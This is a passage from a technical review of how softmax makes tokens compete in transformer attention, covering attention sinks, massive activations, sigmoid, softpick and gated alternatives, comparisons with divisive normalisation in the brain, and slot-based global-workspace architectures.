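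The activations of MLP neurons don't have to sum to a fixed total either. Each neuron computes its activation from the residual stream at its position, and any number of neurons can be active together. A strong activation in one does not directly reduce the activation of another.

Layer normalisation is the closest a transformer comes to making all the contents of the residual stream compete with one another. Before each attention block or MLP reads the stream, it divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so strengthening one content shrinks the rest. The effect is mild unless one content dominates. If a content accounts for a tenth of the vector's squared length and then doubles in strength, contents in perpendicular directions all shrink by the same factor, about 12%, so none of them is eliminated.

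### Longer texts soften the contest

A head's top weight also depends on how many other tokens there are. Suppose the highest and lowest scores differ by D. The top token does best when all n − 1 others have the lowest score, so its weight is at most

e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

With a gap of 5 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.13. Even a token that beats each rival by a factor of 148 must then leave 87% of the weight to the others. The limit for other gaps and lengths is:

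| Score gap D | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 18.1% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97.0% | 76.6% |

Competition between any two tokens also weakens as attention spreads over more tokens. If 1,000 tokens have equal weights and one token's score rises by 1, its weight nearly triples, but every other token's weight falls by only 0.17%.

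Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that in every head that attends to the whole text, every attention weight falls below any chosen threshold once the text is long enough. A model has a finite vocabulary and its layers are continuous functions, so the scores in each head have fixed upper and lower limits. The result holds however large the gap between these limits is. Mudarisov and colleagues extended it from softmax to any normalisation that uses a smooth, positive function of the scores that doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

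The theorem's practical effect depends on how large the gaps are. Veličković and colleagues measured them by feeding about 4,000 tokens of computer code to two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average gap across heads was 5.7 in the smaller version and 5.8 in the larger. At 4,000 tokens, a gap of 5.7 limits the top weight to about 7%, so a typical head spreads its attention widely. But the largest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, respectively. A head with a gap of 14.8 could give one token up to 91% of its weight even among 262,144 tokens. The theorem applies to this head too, but it may only begin to matter at lengths longer than any input the model reads.

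They also tested how the softening affects accuracy by training a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its properties. They trained it on sets of at most 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Spreading attention caused only part of this drop. The head also sometimes gave its highest score to the wrong item, which sharpening the weights can't fix.

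Mudarisov and colleagues tested how many tokens an attention head in GPT-2 can distinguish from the rest of a text. They ran chapters of *War and Peace* through the model and took the N tokens with the largest weights in each head. They then measured how far the combined vector of these tokens lay from the tokens left out, and compared this with the distance expected if N tokens were chosen at random. The two distances became statistically indistinguishable when N reached about 6% of the text, or roughly 60 of 1,024 tokens. The exact figure depends on the sensitivity of the test, but it suggests that a head separates a few dozen tokens from the rest rather than selecting only one.

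There are several ways to keep attention sharp. Veličković and colleagues lowered the softmax temperature, which divides all the scores, whenever the weights were too evenly spread. This raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%, but they stress that it only delays the loss of sharpness. An earlier method they cite multiplies the scores by log n. The limit on the top weight then becomes n^D / (n^D + n − 1), which approaches one as the text grows if D is greater than 1.

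Other methods exclude some tokens completely. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses α-entmax, a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If k relevant tokens have equal scores that are far enough above the rest, each keeps a weight of about 1/k however long the text is. With α = 1.5 and one relevant token, a gap of 2 is enough. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that applying softmax only to the k highest scores also stops attention from spreading as the text grows. This kind of cut-off is much closer to all-or-none than softmax is, because a token just below it contributes nothing. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) instead removes the competition and evaluates each key independently.

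### Training pushes towards a single winner

The results on length treat the scores as given. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) examines how training changes the scores and finds a pressure in the opposite direction, towards low entropy. Its model reduces an attention head to trainable vectors v_i and trainable scores s_i, and the loss depends only on the weighted sum of the vectors. Averaging many vectors can produce the same output as selecting one, and therefore the same loss.

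Training nevertheless prefers one. Let u_i measure how far v_i points in the direction that lowers the loss, and let ū be the average of these numbers, weighted by the a_i. When the loss is logistic, the standard choice for classification, and the target direction has length one, gradient descent in very small steps gives

du_i/dt = γa_i

ds_i/dt = γa_i(u_i − ū)

where γ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. The first equation means that tokens with more weight improve faster. According to the second, which comes straight from the softmax derivative, tokens that are better than average gain score and the others lose it. Each effect strengthens the other. Varre and colleagues compare this to evolutionary models in which a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average.

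They prove that if all scores start equal and the u_i differ, the token with the largest u_i stays ahead and its weight converges to one. The proof guarantees only slow convergence, since its bound on the other weights shrinks with the logarithm of training time. The result also depends on the loss. When the task is to match a target vector as closely as possible, γ vanishes too quickly and the weights concentrate only partly. When they replaced softmax with a function that treats each score separately, such as a sigmoid, the effect disappeared. The proof requires the gradient to stay aligned with a fixed target. This may not hold in a real transformer, but the effect persisted in simulations without exact alignment.

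Larger models show the same tendency. Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, trained with matched settings and computing power. On average, heads in the softmax model put a considerably larger share of their attention weight on their top token.

These findings are compatible with the results on length. Training widens the gaps between scores at the text lengths it uses, but a longer text weakens the effect of whatever gap a head has learned. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the gaps stay moderate partly because, once a head is sharp, the derivative that would push the other scores down further almost vanishes. The drift towards one winner happens over the whole course of training, so it is not ignition, which is a jump in the response to a single input.

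Sharp attention in individual heads implies little about the model as a whole, as an experiment by Varre and colleagues shows. They trained transformers to classify sequences in which any single token was enough to identify the class. Changing one token often reversed the answer of a model with one layer and one head, because the head relied on very few tokens. This happened less often as they added heads and layers. Each head was still selective, but different heads relied on different tokens, so no single token decided the answer.

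### The output softmax and its "bottleneck"

At the final softmax, tokens do compete for one outcome, because the model draws a single token instead of averaging. The probabilities are still graded, and only the draw makes the result all-or-none. A token with a probability of 30% either enters the text or doesn't, and two runs that are identical up to the draw can diverge after it.

The literature also uses the term "softmax bottleneck" for this step, in a different sense. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced it for a limit on which sets of probabilities a model can express. The score of each vocabulary token is the dot product of the final residual stream vector h with a vector w_v for that token. A table of these scores, with one row for every possible context and one column per token, has a rank no greater than the number of dimensions of h. For Qwen3.6-27B, the table has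 248,320 columns but a rank of at most 5,120, so the columns can't all vary independently.

As an example of this limit, suppose h is a single number and three tokens have w = 1, 2 and 3. The third token scores highest when h is positive and the first when h is negative, so the second can never score higher than both others. With two dimensions, any token can score highest if we place the tokens' vectors around a circle and point h at that token's vector. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the top token its correct probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size.

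A model needs more dimensions when many continuations are equally good. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) that representing every possible choice of k equally likely tokens takes 2k dimensions. By that count, 5,120 dimensions suffice for 2,560 equally likely next tokens. This assumes that the layers below can produce exactly the right vector h. If h has small errors, the number of dimensions needed still grows in proportion to k, but with a larger factor.

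This limit probably doesn't cause much trouble in practice. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared a 2.8-billion-parameter model's predictions with the frequencies of next tokens in its training data. An unconstrained table of the same rank, 2,560, could fit the frequencies more closely than the model did, so rank alone didn't explain the model's errors. It is unknown whether this would hold for a larger sample of contexts.

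Godey and Artzi argue that the same narrow step does more damage during training. The error signal has one number for each vocabulary token, but the layers below receive only as many numbers as h has dimensions. Across five families of models, this step removed 95% to 99% of the signal's magnitude. They also trained eight models with the same transformer layers, varying the width of this step from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The widest needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the narrowest reached after 11 billion. Another experiment used an artificial language in which each text repeats one symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express it perfectly, yet a model with 576 failed to learn it when the vocabulary was large. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce both problems by adding a second route for predictions and error signals.

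This capacity limit does not make tokens compete, and can even make their scores rise together. If two tokens have similar vectors, a change in h that raises one score raises the other too, so the model can't easily favour one token over the other.

### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Neuroscientists have a formula much like softmax. In divisive normalisation, which David Heeger proposed in 1992 to explain responses in the primary visual cortex, the activity of a whole group of neurons scales down each neuron's response:

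response_i = R_i^n / (σ^n + Σ_j R_j^n)

R_i is the input that drives neuron i, and n and σ are constants. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) presents softmax attention as a special case of this idea. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) objects that the two are only similar, because the brain's version uses a power where softmax uses an exponential. That difference is smaller than it looks, because the formula equals a softmax of n × log R_i when σ is zero.

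The constant σ makes a larger difference. With n = 2 and σ = 1, a single active neuron responds at 0.5 to an input of 1 and at 0.99 to an input of 10, so weak evidence gives a weak response. Softmax has no such constant, so lowering all scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. A head's weights still sum to 1 when no token is relevant, which is why a token with a short value vector is useful: putting most of the weight on it keeps the head's output small.

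The resemblance is closest in experiments on V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. The review *Attention* explains that when two stimuli appear in the part of the visual field a V4 neuron responds to, the neuron's response is a weighted average of the responses each would produce alone. If one stimulus alone produces 60 spikes per second and the other 20, the pair might produce 40. Attending to one stimulus moves the response towards what it would produce alone. In the same way, an attention head's output moves towards v_j when the score for position j rises.

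These findings support a theory called biased competition, in which objects compete for processing and the current task favours some of them. In a transformer, the query plays the role of the task. But *Attention modulates human visual responses to objects by tuning sharpening* reports that competition in the visual system is stronger between stimuli that are close together or have similar representations. When one token's score rises in a softmax, all the other tokens lose the same fraction of their weight, and tokens with similar values have the least effect on each other's contents.

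Biased competition also takes place in a common arena. *Selective visual processing across competition episodes* (Schneider, 2013) describes a version in which every object gets a weight relative to all the others, and the weights influence a race into visual short-term memory. This store holds three or four objects, and only those are available for speech or deliberate action. The same weights determine where the eyes move next. In an experiment by Schneider and Heiner Deubel, people prepared an eye movement to one object while a letter-like target flashed briefly at that object or beside it. They recognised the target best at the place they were about to look at, and performed much worse when it was only one degree away. Selecting where to look therefore constrained which objects they could recognise well. Separate attention heads have no built-in constraint that makes selection in one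 limit selection in another, and no small store that the selected items enter.

Timing is another difference. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) models normalisation as a process that unfolds over time. Neurons amplify one another, and a higher visual area sends signals back to a lower one. In this model, competition within an area suppresses weakly driven neurons and reduces the number of independent patterns through which the two areas communicate. A transformer computes each softmax in one step, and higher layers cannot send anything back to change the result.

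Even with feedback, the winner in Pal and colleagues' model does not completely suppress its competitors, and average firing rates rise smoothly with the contrast of the image. So normalisation alone doesn't produce ignition in the brain either. Such a sudden jump in activity would need a further process that repeatedly amplifies a small lead. Within one pass of a transformer, only the sequence of layers could provide this, if later heads kept adding weight to whatever earlier heads had favoured.

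## Training experiments that weaken or remove softmax competition

If transformers need competition between tokens, models trained without it should perform worse or select information in some other way. Since 2024, researchers have trained many models that weaken or remove this competition, mostly because softmax has side effects that make models harder to compress. Some designs drop only the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weights can total less than one. Others also stop a higher score for one token from lowering the weights of the rest, and only these designs test whether competition is necessary.

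### What a head does when nothing matches

One attention head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and has no useful information to retrieve for most other tokens. Its attention weights must still sum to one at every position. If it spread them evenly over the text, it would add an average of irrelevant vectors to the residual stream.

Training solves this by turning one token, usually the first, into an attention sink. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and in one head the first scores 10 while all the others score 0. The first token gets 95.7% of the weight, but its value vector is close to zero, so the head adds very little to the residual stream. If one of the other tokens is a match and scores 15, it gets 99.3% of the weight, and the head copies its content almost in full.

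The sink therefore works as a threshold. If its score is s_0 and its value vector is zero, the head's output is

y = Σ e^(s_i) v_i / (e^(s_0) + Σ e^(s_i))

where the sums run over all the other tokens. The term e^(s_0) has the same role as the constant σ in the brain's divisive normalisation, so weak evidence produces a weak response.

The first token is convenient for this because every later position can attend to it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues identified the pattern in 2023 while studying how models could process very long streams of text with a limited key-value cache. When they discarded the first tokens' entries, performance collapsed, although those tokens carried little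 content. Keeping those entries made generation stable again.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) traced attention sinks to softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one. Sinks appeared even in small models after effective training on enough data, and they stored surplus attention without contributing much to the output. When the researchers replaced softmax with sigmoid weights that had no fixed total, no sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

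In 2025, Barbero and co-authors proposed that sinks help models by limiting how much attention mixes vectors from different positions. After many layers of mixing, the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a nearly empty first token mixes in very little. This fits the threshold account and adds a reason for a head to stay inactive when it has no strong match.

### A task that softmax cannot solve without a sink

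Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax model must form attention sinks to solve some tasks. In his task, each text consists of a start token without content, one trigger token, and other tokens with random contents. The model must output the average of all the vectors after the start token, up to and including the trigger's own, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

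The proof for a single layer works by contradiction. Suppose the head solves the task but puts substantial weight on a content token at some position without a trigger. In a shorter text with fewer other tokens, that token would get at least as much weight. If the text is short enough, no other token can cancel its contribution, so the output can be zero only if the value matrix maps the token's vector to almost zero. But the same token could also come before a trigger, where the head has to include it in the average, and it can't do that if the value matrix has removed it. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must therefore approach one wherever there is no trigger.

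ReLU attention avoids the problem because it sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU head that solves the task perfectly without attending to the start token. He also trained small models of both kinds on sequences of 16 tokens. The softmax models developed strong sinks, while the ReLU models reached similar accuracy without them.

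The proof applies to any attention method whose weights always add up to at least some positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises an existing weight. This required minimum total is therefore the cause of sinks. Competition between tokens would not produce them on its own, because a head whose total weight could fall to zero would have no leftover weight to assign.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head had no sink. The theorem also covers only networks made entirely of attention layers, and the MLPs in a real model might cancel unwanted output. The theorem explains why sinks are a natural solution, but a real head with a sink might have worked without one.

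### Massive activations are a separate effect

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which are residual stream coordinates thousands of times larger than the typical one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the connection in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token's vector, and these values remain until the MLP in layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign. The first token can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text doesn't affect its early processing. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first, but few did at later positions.

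Heads read the residual stream only after layer normalisation has rescaled it. This rescaling usually makes the stream's contents compete only mildly, but at the first token a few coordinates are so large that all the others become negligible. The first token's key is therefore nearly identical in every text, and heads can easily learn queries that match it.

A massive activation resembles the winner in a workspace, but it carries almost no information about the text because it is nearly the same for every prompt. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that it emerges abruptly in one layer and then keeps a stable direction. It is also much larger than the activations around it and influences heads across most of the network. Size, persistence and wide influence are therefore not enough to identify a workspace, whose contents must also vary with the input.

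Which coordinates become largest at the sink seems to be a matter of chance in training. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in random seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink were different in each version.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. This timing is compatible with massive activations helping to create sinks, but training experiments show that sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The standard model's largest activation was 3,818, and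 46.0% of its heads had a sink. Adding another normalisation step after each attention block and MLP reduced the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Replacing layer normalisation with a function that treats each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 but raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Both changed models predicted text at least as well as the original.

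When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024, the share of heads with sinks fell to 13.0%, but the largest activation grew to 38,470. They infer that sinks mainly help the model predict from nearby text, by letting a head ignore distant tokens.

Training itself may also cause massive activations. Many later positions attend to the sink, so it receives error signals from all of them. Layer normalisation weakens these signals in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a large vector limits the size of the token's updates. McClendon and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers weakened the signals directly. Massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained.

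### Weights that don't compete

Sigmoid attention removes the competition between tokens. It gives a token with score s_i the weight 1/(1 + e^(−s_i)), which lies between zero and one and doesn't depend on any other token's score. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) applies it to single-cell data and argues that this independence suits gene regulation and keeps training stable.

Independent weights can have a large sum. If 1,000 tokens all score 0, sigmoid attention gives each a weight of 0.5, and the head adds 500 times their average to the residual stream. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, found that it was crucial to control the size of attention outputs early in training. With suitable normalisation, sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, images and speech at a range of sizes.

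This is the most direct evidence that tokens don't have to compete within a head. Ramapuram and colleagues also released a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. Varre and colleagues compared the two and found that softmax heads concentrate more of their weight on one token. Some of that difference may come from attention sinks, because the top token in a softmax head is often the first token in the text.

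A later comparison seems to contradict this result. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 and 3 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks. At the smaller size, sigmoid attention raised the loss on unseen text by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score from 48.3% to 32.2%, roughly chance level. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to attention that is too diffuse to pick out a single token.

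Their version of sigmoid attention makes such a failure likely because it divides every weight by the length of the sequence. With 1,024 tokens, no token can get more than about 0.1% of full weight, however well it matches. A negative offset inside the sigmoid would also keep the total weight small at the start of training, but would still let a strong match approach a weight of one. Dividing by length could also hurt results on short benchmark questions, since a head trained on 1,024 tokens would produce much larger outputs on 100. Because the experiment removed sharp attention together with competition, we can't tell from it which of the two the model needed.

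### Softpick and its problems with scale

Softpick lets a head output nothing but keeps a shared denominator. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, defined the weight of token i as

a_i = max(e^(s_i) − 1, 0) / Σ_j |e^(s_j) − 1|

Any token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator. For scores of 2, 1 and −1, the weights are 0.73, 0.20 and 0, which sum to 0.93. If all scores are negative, every weight is zero and the head outputs zero. Tokens with positive scores still compete for weight.

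Zuhri and colleagues trained a softmax model and a softpick model at each of two sizes, 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. By this measure, 63% of heads in the smaller softmax model and 15% in the larger one had sinks, while neither softpick model had any. In the smaller softpick model, more than 99% of attention weights were exactly zero. One head that attended mainly to the first token under softmax gave no weight to any token in one sample text under softpick, and attended to specific tokens in two others.

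The smaller softpick model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart, with a final training loss 0.004 higher. The larger softpick model's loss was 0.12 higher than its counterpart's, and it scored lower on every benchmark. Zuhri and colleagues suggest two causes. Some heads may become permanently inactive, and tokens with negative scores may inflate softpick's denominator in long texts, a problem they call underscoring.

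To see how underscoring works, suppose one relevant token scores 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score −2. Under softmax, the relevant token gets 52% of the weight and the irrelevant ones share the other 48%. Softpick gives the irrelevant tokens no weight, but each still adds 0.86 to the denominator, so the relevant token gets only 15% and the head copies it too weakly.

*Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) examines why leaving negative scores out of softpick's denominator fails. This change would prevent underscoring, but a model with it didn't learn when trained from scratch. At the start of training, every layer has positions where all of a head's scores are negative, so the denominator is zero and no error signal reaches the scores. Where the denominator is merely close to zero, gradients exceed 10^12. Softpick itself avoids this because negative scores keep its denominator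 above zero.

Sood and colleagues had more success with a variant that computes the same weights as softpick but ignores the negative scores' share of the denominator when calculating training updates. At 230 million parameters, this variant retrieved a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of text every time, whereas softpick never did. But a softpick model with 130 million parameters had succeeded 99.8% of the time. They trained only one model of each kind and size, so chance could explain part of this reversal. Their results still show that the problem lies in how softpick scales and trains its weights, so they provide little evidence about whether tokens need to compete.

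Zhao and colleagues also tested a function they call softpick, which differs from the original softpick. It computes an ordinary softmax, subtracts 1/n from each weight, where n is the number of tokens, and sets negative results to zero. Tokens with below-average weights therefore contribute nothing, and the remaining weights sum to less than one. This removes only the requirement of a fixed total, so tokens still compete and attention can still be sharp. The function performed best of the 19 modifications they tested at 1.2 billion parameters, and it also beat ordinary softmax at 3 billion.

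### Gates and learned sinks

The designs used in large released models keep softmax but give each head another way to output almost nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a number between zero and one, which the model computes from the current residual stream. A head can then distribute its weights as usual while the gate scales its output to near zero. The paper's models, including one with 1.7 billion parameters, were trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and showed no attention sinks. The researchers credit the improved performance to the gate's non-linearity and to gate values that are often near zero.

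Learned sink terms are a simpler change, in which each head adds a trainable constant to the softmax denominator. This has the same effect as adding a permanent extra token whose value vector is zero. The weights on the actual tokens can then sum to less than one, and the first token no longer has to serve as a sink.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, compared these two designs with ordinary attention at 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, using 20 training tokens per parameter. Both scored slightly higher than ordinary attention on average at every size. The table sets their largest models beside the other replacements:

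| Design | Do tokens compete? | Parameters; training tokens | Test | Softmax | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid divided by length | No | 3B; 23B | 12 benchmarks | 49.9% | 31.9% |
| Softpick | Partly | 340M; 52B | LAMBADA | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| Softpick | Partly | 1.8B; 104B | LAMBADA | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| Softmax minus 1/n | Yes | 3B; 23B | 12 benchmarks | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Learned sink term | Yes | 2B; 40B | 10 benchmarks | 45.5% | 46.4% |
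| One gate per head | Yes | 2B; 40B | 10 benchmarks | 45.5% | 46.3% |

Fu and colleagues also list which released models use which design. Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen2 and Qwen3 have ordinary softmax attention. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 have learned sink terms, while Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gates. In DeepSeek-V4 the first token still receives substantial attention, so a learned sink term doesn't always fully replace the first token as a sink.

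### Sinks can select whole heads

A sink also affects how much a head contributes compared with other heads. Let A be the weight on the sink. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output equals (1 − A) times the output it would have if softmax ran over the other tokens alone. With 90% of the weight on the sink, the head produces a tenth of that output. Fu and colleagues point out that 1 − A therefore acts as a gate on the head.

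They compare an attention layer to a mixture of experts, in which a router decides how much each of several subnetworks contributes. The heads are the experts, and their sinks do the routing. On this view, selection happens twice. Tokens compete within each head, and the head's sink determines how much the winning tokens affect the residual stream.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues support the comparison. Giving each head its own gate reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 6.4% without making predictions worse. The share was 31.2% when all heads at a position shared a single gate, and 41.3% when the gates did not vary with the input. Sinks therefore seem to provide a control that differs between heads and responds to the text. Ran-Milo gives the example of a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but, on Wikipedia articles, attends almost entirely to the first token.

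However, heads can be selected without competing with each other. Each head's sink weight depends only on that head's own scores, and opening one gate doesn't close any other, so all the heads in a layer could be active together, or none. Many mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, select a fixed number of experts, so selecting one excludes another.

Fu and colleagues found that a small set of heads dominates. When they averaged each head's gate over many tokens, the same heads were active across different datasets, and this imbalance grew during training. This looks more like a fixed division between useful and idle heads than a separate competition for each input, although averages can hide switching from one token to the next. Adding a penalty that encouraged more even use of heads raised average scores by between 0.15 and 1.4 points in the nine comparisons they ran, so the imbalance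 doesn't seem to help.

### Dispensable in training, but perhaps not afterwards

Experiments with gates and learned sinks show that models don't need heads to distribute a fixed total of attention, but tokens still compete within each head in both designs. The evidence that models don't need this competition either comes mainly from the sigmoid attention models of Ramapuram and colleagues. Qwen3.6-27B offers indirect support, since most of its layers use linear attention without softmax, although tokens may still interfere with one another in those layers' fixed-size state.

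Sharp selection appears harder to do without. Zhao and colleagues observed that the worst-performing attention designs made it harder to focus on one token, while those that improved performance preserved this ability. But a head can be selective without making tokens compete. A sigmoid head computes each token's weight from that token's score alone, so it can give one token a weight of 0.99 and each of the others 0.01.

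A model trained with softmax may depend on competition that another model never learned to use. For example, Sun and colleagues' models predicted text just as well when trained without massive activations, but McClendon and colleagues note that removing these activations from a finished model can damage it. Sood and colleagues saw a similar dependence in a trained softpick model. Retrieval broke when they abruptly removed the negative scores from the softpick denominator. When they gradually reduced the negative scores' contribution to 11% during further training, the rest of the network could adapt and retrieval survived, but it collapsed when they removed the remainder.

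Removing competition between tokens does not rule out a limited workspace, because a model with sigmoid attention could still learn to reserve a few directions of the residual stream for information that many later components read.

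## Experiments that build in, widen or remove a bottleneck

Replacing softmax changes how tokens compete but not the routes between layers and positions. Other experiments change those routes. Some make all positions communicate through a few shared vectors, while others change the width of the residual stream, limit the memory of earlier tokens or let a model reason without sampling tokens. These experiments measure how imposing a bottleneck helps or harms a model, but they can't show whether an ordinary transformer has learned a workspace of its own.

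### Positions that communicate through shared slots

In a standard transformer, an attention head can copy information directly from one position to another. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced this direct copying with a small set of vectors called slots. Positions can exchange information only by writing to the slots and reading from them.

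To write, each slot forms a query from its current contents, and every position supplies a key and a value. If M is the matrix of slots and R the matrix of position vectors, the new material for the slots is

softmax(M W_q (R W_k)ᵀ / √d) R W_v

where d is the number of dimensions in a key. The softmax runs over positions, so positions compete for a share of each slot. In a stricter version, only the k positions with the highest scores can write. Learned gates then determine how much of its old contents each slot keeps.

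In the broadcast step, each position forms a query, compares it with a key from every slot, and adds the weighted sum of the slots' values to its own vector. An MLP then processes each position, and the next layer writes to the updated slots and broadcasts from them again. The design therefore has a limited store, competition to enter it, broadcast, and selection that depends on what the store already holds. Information can move between positions only through the slots, but it can reach the output without them because every position also keeps its own vector.

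In one test, a four-layer model had to judge whether three clusters of points formed an equilateral triangle. The model passed information between its 256 image patches through eight slots, and it learned faster and became more accurate than a standard transformer. It also learned faster on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes. Running ordinary attention twice per layer didn't match this result, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. Resetting the slots at every layer slowed learning.

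The evidence from video is weaker. On CATER, where a model must locate an object that other objects may be hiding, the workspace model scored 71.3% and the standard transformer 70.8%, a gap about as large as the reported variation. The test also barely imposed a bottleneck, since the video had only ten positions and the workspace had eight slots.

Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots in a different kind of network, which predicts the paths of bouncing balls and whose modules normally communicate in pairs:

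| Communication | Separation of the balls (1 is perfect) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots did worse than direct communication, and one with ten did only slightly better. So a workspace can be too small or too large, at least for this task.

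Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023), in *Associative Transformer*, compared the slot design with vision transformers, which apply ordinary attention to image patches. They also tested their own model, which keeps ordinary attention and adds a workspace layer:

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 images | Triangles | Relational questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots instead of attention | 2.2M | 75.3% | 91.7% | 73.4% |
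| Vision transformer, small | 14.9M | 79.5% | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Vision transformer, base | 85.7M | 83.8% | 99.6% | 63.4% |
| Associative Transformer, small | 15.8M | 83.3% | 99.5% | 76.8% |

The relational questions come from Sort-of-CLEVR and involve more than one object, for example "What is the shape of the object closest to the red one?" The slots helped greatly on these questions but lowered accuracy on image classification. Model size doesn't explain the drop, because a slot model with 16.6 million parameters reached only 72.5% on CIFAR-10. The triangle result is the reverse of what Goyal and colleagues reported, so the advantage on that task seems to depend on the baseline or the training set-up.

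Sun and colleagues then removed parts of their small model, which averaged 79.7% on three image tasks. Without the workspace layer, the average was 77.4%. When the layer stayed but could attend to all tokens instead of a selected few, the average was 73.8%, lower than with no workspace. Removing ordinary attention reduced it to 73.3%, so the workspace worked best as an addition to direct communication.

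However, this layer probably doesn't work as a workspace once training ends. Its memory collects patterns from many training images and then stays frozen during evaluation. The model can use the stored patterns to process a test image, but the image's own contents don't compete for entry into the memory. The gain may therefore come from a better long-term memory.

A standard transformer has no layer that forces positions to communicate through a few slots, so any shared store would have to be learned during training.

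### The Perceiver's bottleneck is narrow in only one respect

The Perceiver, a network for images, sound and other inputs, reads its input into a fixed number of internal vectors and does most of its processing there. *Perceiver* (2021) explains that the purpose is to save computation. Attention among M inputs takes on the order of M² comparisons, while reading them into N vectors takes M × N. For an image of 50,176 pixels and 512 internal vectors, reading the pixels into the vectors takes 98 times fewer comparisons than attention among the pixels.

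The best Perceiver model read the image eight times and scored 78.0% on the ImageNet classification benchmark. Given the same information about pixel positions, a vision transformer scored 76.7% and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 73.5%. The usual versions of those two models scored 77.9% and 77.6%, about the same as the Perceiver. More readings improved accuracy, which suggests that a single reading missed useful detail.

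All information from the image must pass through the internal vectors to affect the answer, so they are a single route. They hardly limit capacity, though. The network reduces the number of vectors by a factor of 98, but the internal vectors have 1,024 numbers each, or 524,288 in total, which is more than the image's 150,528 colour values.

Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that the design nevertheless does what a workspace should. Their version reads from several modules, processes the contents and sends the result back. They tested it on small memory tasks against versions that lacked attention for reading and writing, attention inside the workspace, or both.

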